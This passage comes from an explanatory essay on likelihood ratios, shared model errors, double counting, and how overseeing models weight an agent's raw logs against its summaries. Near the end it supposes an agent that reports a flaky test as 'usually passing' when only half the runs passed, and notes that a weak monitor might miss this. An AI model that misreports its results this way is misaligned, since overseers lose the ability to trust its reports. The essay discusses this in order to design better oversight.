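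The Forensic Science Regulator also tells experts to keep the question of where a trace came from apart from the question of what somebody did. The X-ray report needs the same care, because a ratio for an opacity is not a ratio for pneumonia. Take the earlier model with a ratio of 18, which reports 90% of real opacities and a false one in 5% of clear X-rays. Suppose that 90% of the patients with pneumonia have an opacity, and so do 30% of the others, for other reasons. If the model's report depends only on the opacity, then:

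P(report | pneumonia) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815

P(report | no pneumonia) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

The ratio for pneumonia is 0.815 / 0.305, or about 2.7. The same sentence is strong evidence of an opacity but weak evidence of pneumonia.

Lund and Iyer, prominent critics of the practice at NIST, argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) that Bayesian theory tells a person how to revise her own opinions, not how to transfer information from an expert to someone else who has to decide. The expert's ratio reflects the expert's own judgment of how probable the findings are, so a juror who multiplies her prior odds by it adopts that judgment without examining it. Lund and Iyer would accept the ratio as one possible way to communicate, but they deny that logic requires it.

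Their later paper, *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions* (2024), considers how the recipient could judge the weight of an expert's opinion for herself. She could use validation data, meaning results from cases where the truth is known, to compare how often experts give that opinion when it is right and when it is wrong. This suits models better than people, because a hospital can run a model on thousands of X-rays whose contents are known and measure the ratio for its reports. But if the model reads the note in those tests, the hospital has to compare patients with similar notes. Otherwise the reports will correlate with pneumonia partly because the notes do, and the measured ratio will count the note's contribution a second time.

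### When two models agree

An overseer who doubts one model can ask another. If both report an opacity, the ratio for the pair is:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × P(second agrees | opacity) / P(second agrees | no opacity)

Both probabilities here are for cases where the first model has already reported an opacity. If the models err independently, the second report multiplies the ratio by another 18, to 324. But the same fold of skin may lead both models to report a false opacity if they learned from similar images and radiologists' reports. Suppose the second model agrees with 95% of the first model's correct reports and 60% of its false ones. Its agreement then multiplies the ratio by only 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6. The table assumes that 20% of the X-rays contain an opacity.

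| Who reports the opacity | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an opacity |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 18 | 82% |
| Two models that err independently | 324 | 99% |
| Two models that share many errors | 28.5 | 88% |
| Two copies that always answer alike | 18 | 82% |

Shared errors limit how much adding more models helps. If 3% of clear X-rays contain something that misleads every model trained on that kind of data, all of them will report a false opacity on at least 3% of clear X-rays. The ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.03, or about 33, even if the hospital consults a hundred models.

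The 60% figure is invented, but models do make the same errors. When models miscounted Alzahrani and colleagues' altered pictures, they mostly gave the usual number, so they will often have agreed on the same wrong answer.

A hospital can measure how much the models' errors overlap by giving both the same 1,000 clear X-rays. If each falsely reports an opacity in 50 of them, independent errors would coincide on about 2.5 X-rays, while the errors of the models in the third row would coincide on 30. To get a second reading worth more than 1.6, the hospital could use a model trained on different data or, better, order a different kind of scan, which would serve the same purpose as Hacking's second microscope.

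Shared errors and double counting also compound. If two copies of the model read the note and each reports 8 to 1 as what the image shows, an overseer who multiplies all the odds together gets 4 × 8 × 8, or 256 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6% when the evidence supports only 89%.

### When the overseer is a model

The overseer who reads an agent's log and the agent's summary of it may itself be a model. An overseer should give the same weight to a record and to an accurate count of what it contains. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using coin tosses. The models saw either the full sequence of heads and tails or just the totals, then estimated how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. Someone with no prior opinion about the coin who has seen k heads in n tosses should expect heads with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2).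 The order of the tosses doesn't affect this probability, so the two forms are the same evidence.

The researchers measured how far a model's estimate followed the evidence, where 1 means fully and 0 means not at all. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, a written-out record of 64 tosses scored 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32. Stated totals or a stated rate mostly scored between 0.5 and 1.0, though a summary of 64 tosses reached only 0.31 in Gemma-3-12B. Part of the gap came from which question the models were asked. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, they scored 0.43 to 0.66 with the record and 0.93 to 1.02 with the totals. Larger models did better, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.97 with the record.

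A model can give the right estimate but put too much or too little weight on the evidence behind it. To test this, Li and colleagues added sixteen new coin tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. Someone who has seen 32 heads in 64 tosses and then sees 12 heads in 16 should move from 50% to 55%, but will move to 61% if they treat the old evidence as only 20 tosses. The nine models treated the 64 tosses as between 20 and 53 when they were written out as a record, and as between 9 and 151 when they were stated as totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. On one of the questions, Qwen3-32B gave a summary five times as much weight as the record it summarised.

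Writing out the counts before answering largely solved this problem. The three models tested with reasoning then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a record or a summary. However, their answers followed the written count even when they had miscounted. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

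Li and colleagues didn't test whether a model relies on the record or the summary when the two contradict each other. But suppose an agent ran an unreliable test 64 times and wrote that it "usually passes" when only half the runs passed. A small overseeing model that can barely extract a proportion from 64 written-out results would struggle to notice the error. The developer can reduce this risk by having ordinary software count the passes and failures and give the model the totals.

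### Whether oversight should change

A designer could keep relying on separated reports by arguing that a working distinction between observation and inference is enough. Scientists have never needed observations free of all theory. Lavoisier could use Priestley's water levels even though he rejected Priestley's phlogiston theory. An overseer needs only a report that doesn't depend on the claim she is testing, and she can check for that by changing what the model receives. She also has to rely on some kind of summary, because an agent's log is usually too long to read in full.

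The drawback is that she has to establish the distinction again for every question and every version of the system. If a software update starts sending the note to the model before the image, the report will have the same headings, but its findings will include part of the conclusion. Nothing in the report will look wrong, and the extra agreement between the note and the findings will look like confirmation.

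A stricter designer would let the overseer rely only on records held outside the model, such as the image file, the log and the source document. As long as the agent can't tamper with these records, they stay free of its beliefs, goals and interpretations. The case for this approach is strong for coding agents, because software can list the files an agent never opened without relying on the agent's report. The records also remain available for reinterpretation if someone later learns that a machine was faulty.

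But somebody has to read the record. If a radiologist examines the whole X-ray, the model has saved no work, and her own expectations can colour what she sees. If the hospital gives the X-ray to a second model instead, it is still relying on a model's observation report. This policy also leaves the overseer with nothing to check when a model answers from parametric knowledge, and a log contains only the results of commands that the agent chose to run.

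Separating observation from inference can also serve the more modest purpose of locating disagreement. Suppose one model diagnoses pneumonia and another doesn't. If both report an opacity, they disagree about its cause, and a physician who knows the patient's history can settle the matter. If only one reports it, a radiologist can check that part of the lung. Experts can then spend their time where it is most likely to change the result. Each description must be specific enough for someone else to confirm or reject, but it doesn't have to be free of inference.

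Sending a radiologist only the cases where the models disagree misses the errors they share. With the invented figures above, the two models that share errors would disagree on 40 of 1,000 clear X-rays and agree on a false opacity in 30. The radiologist would see the 40 but not the 30. The hospital would have to send her a random sample of the cases where the models agree too. If a fifth of its X-rays contain an opacity, about 12% of the opacities that both models report would be false, so a random sample of 50 of these should include around six false ones.
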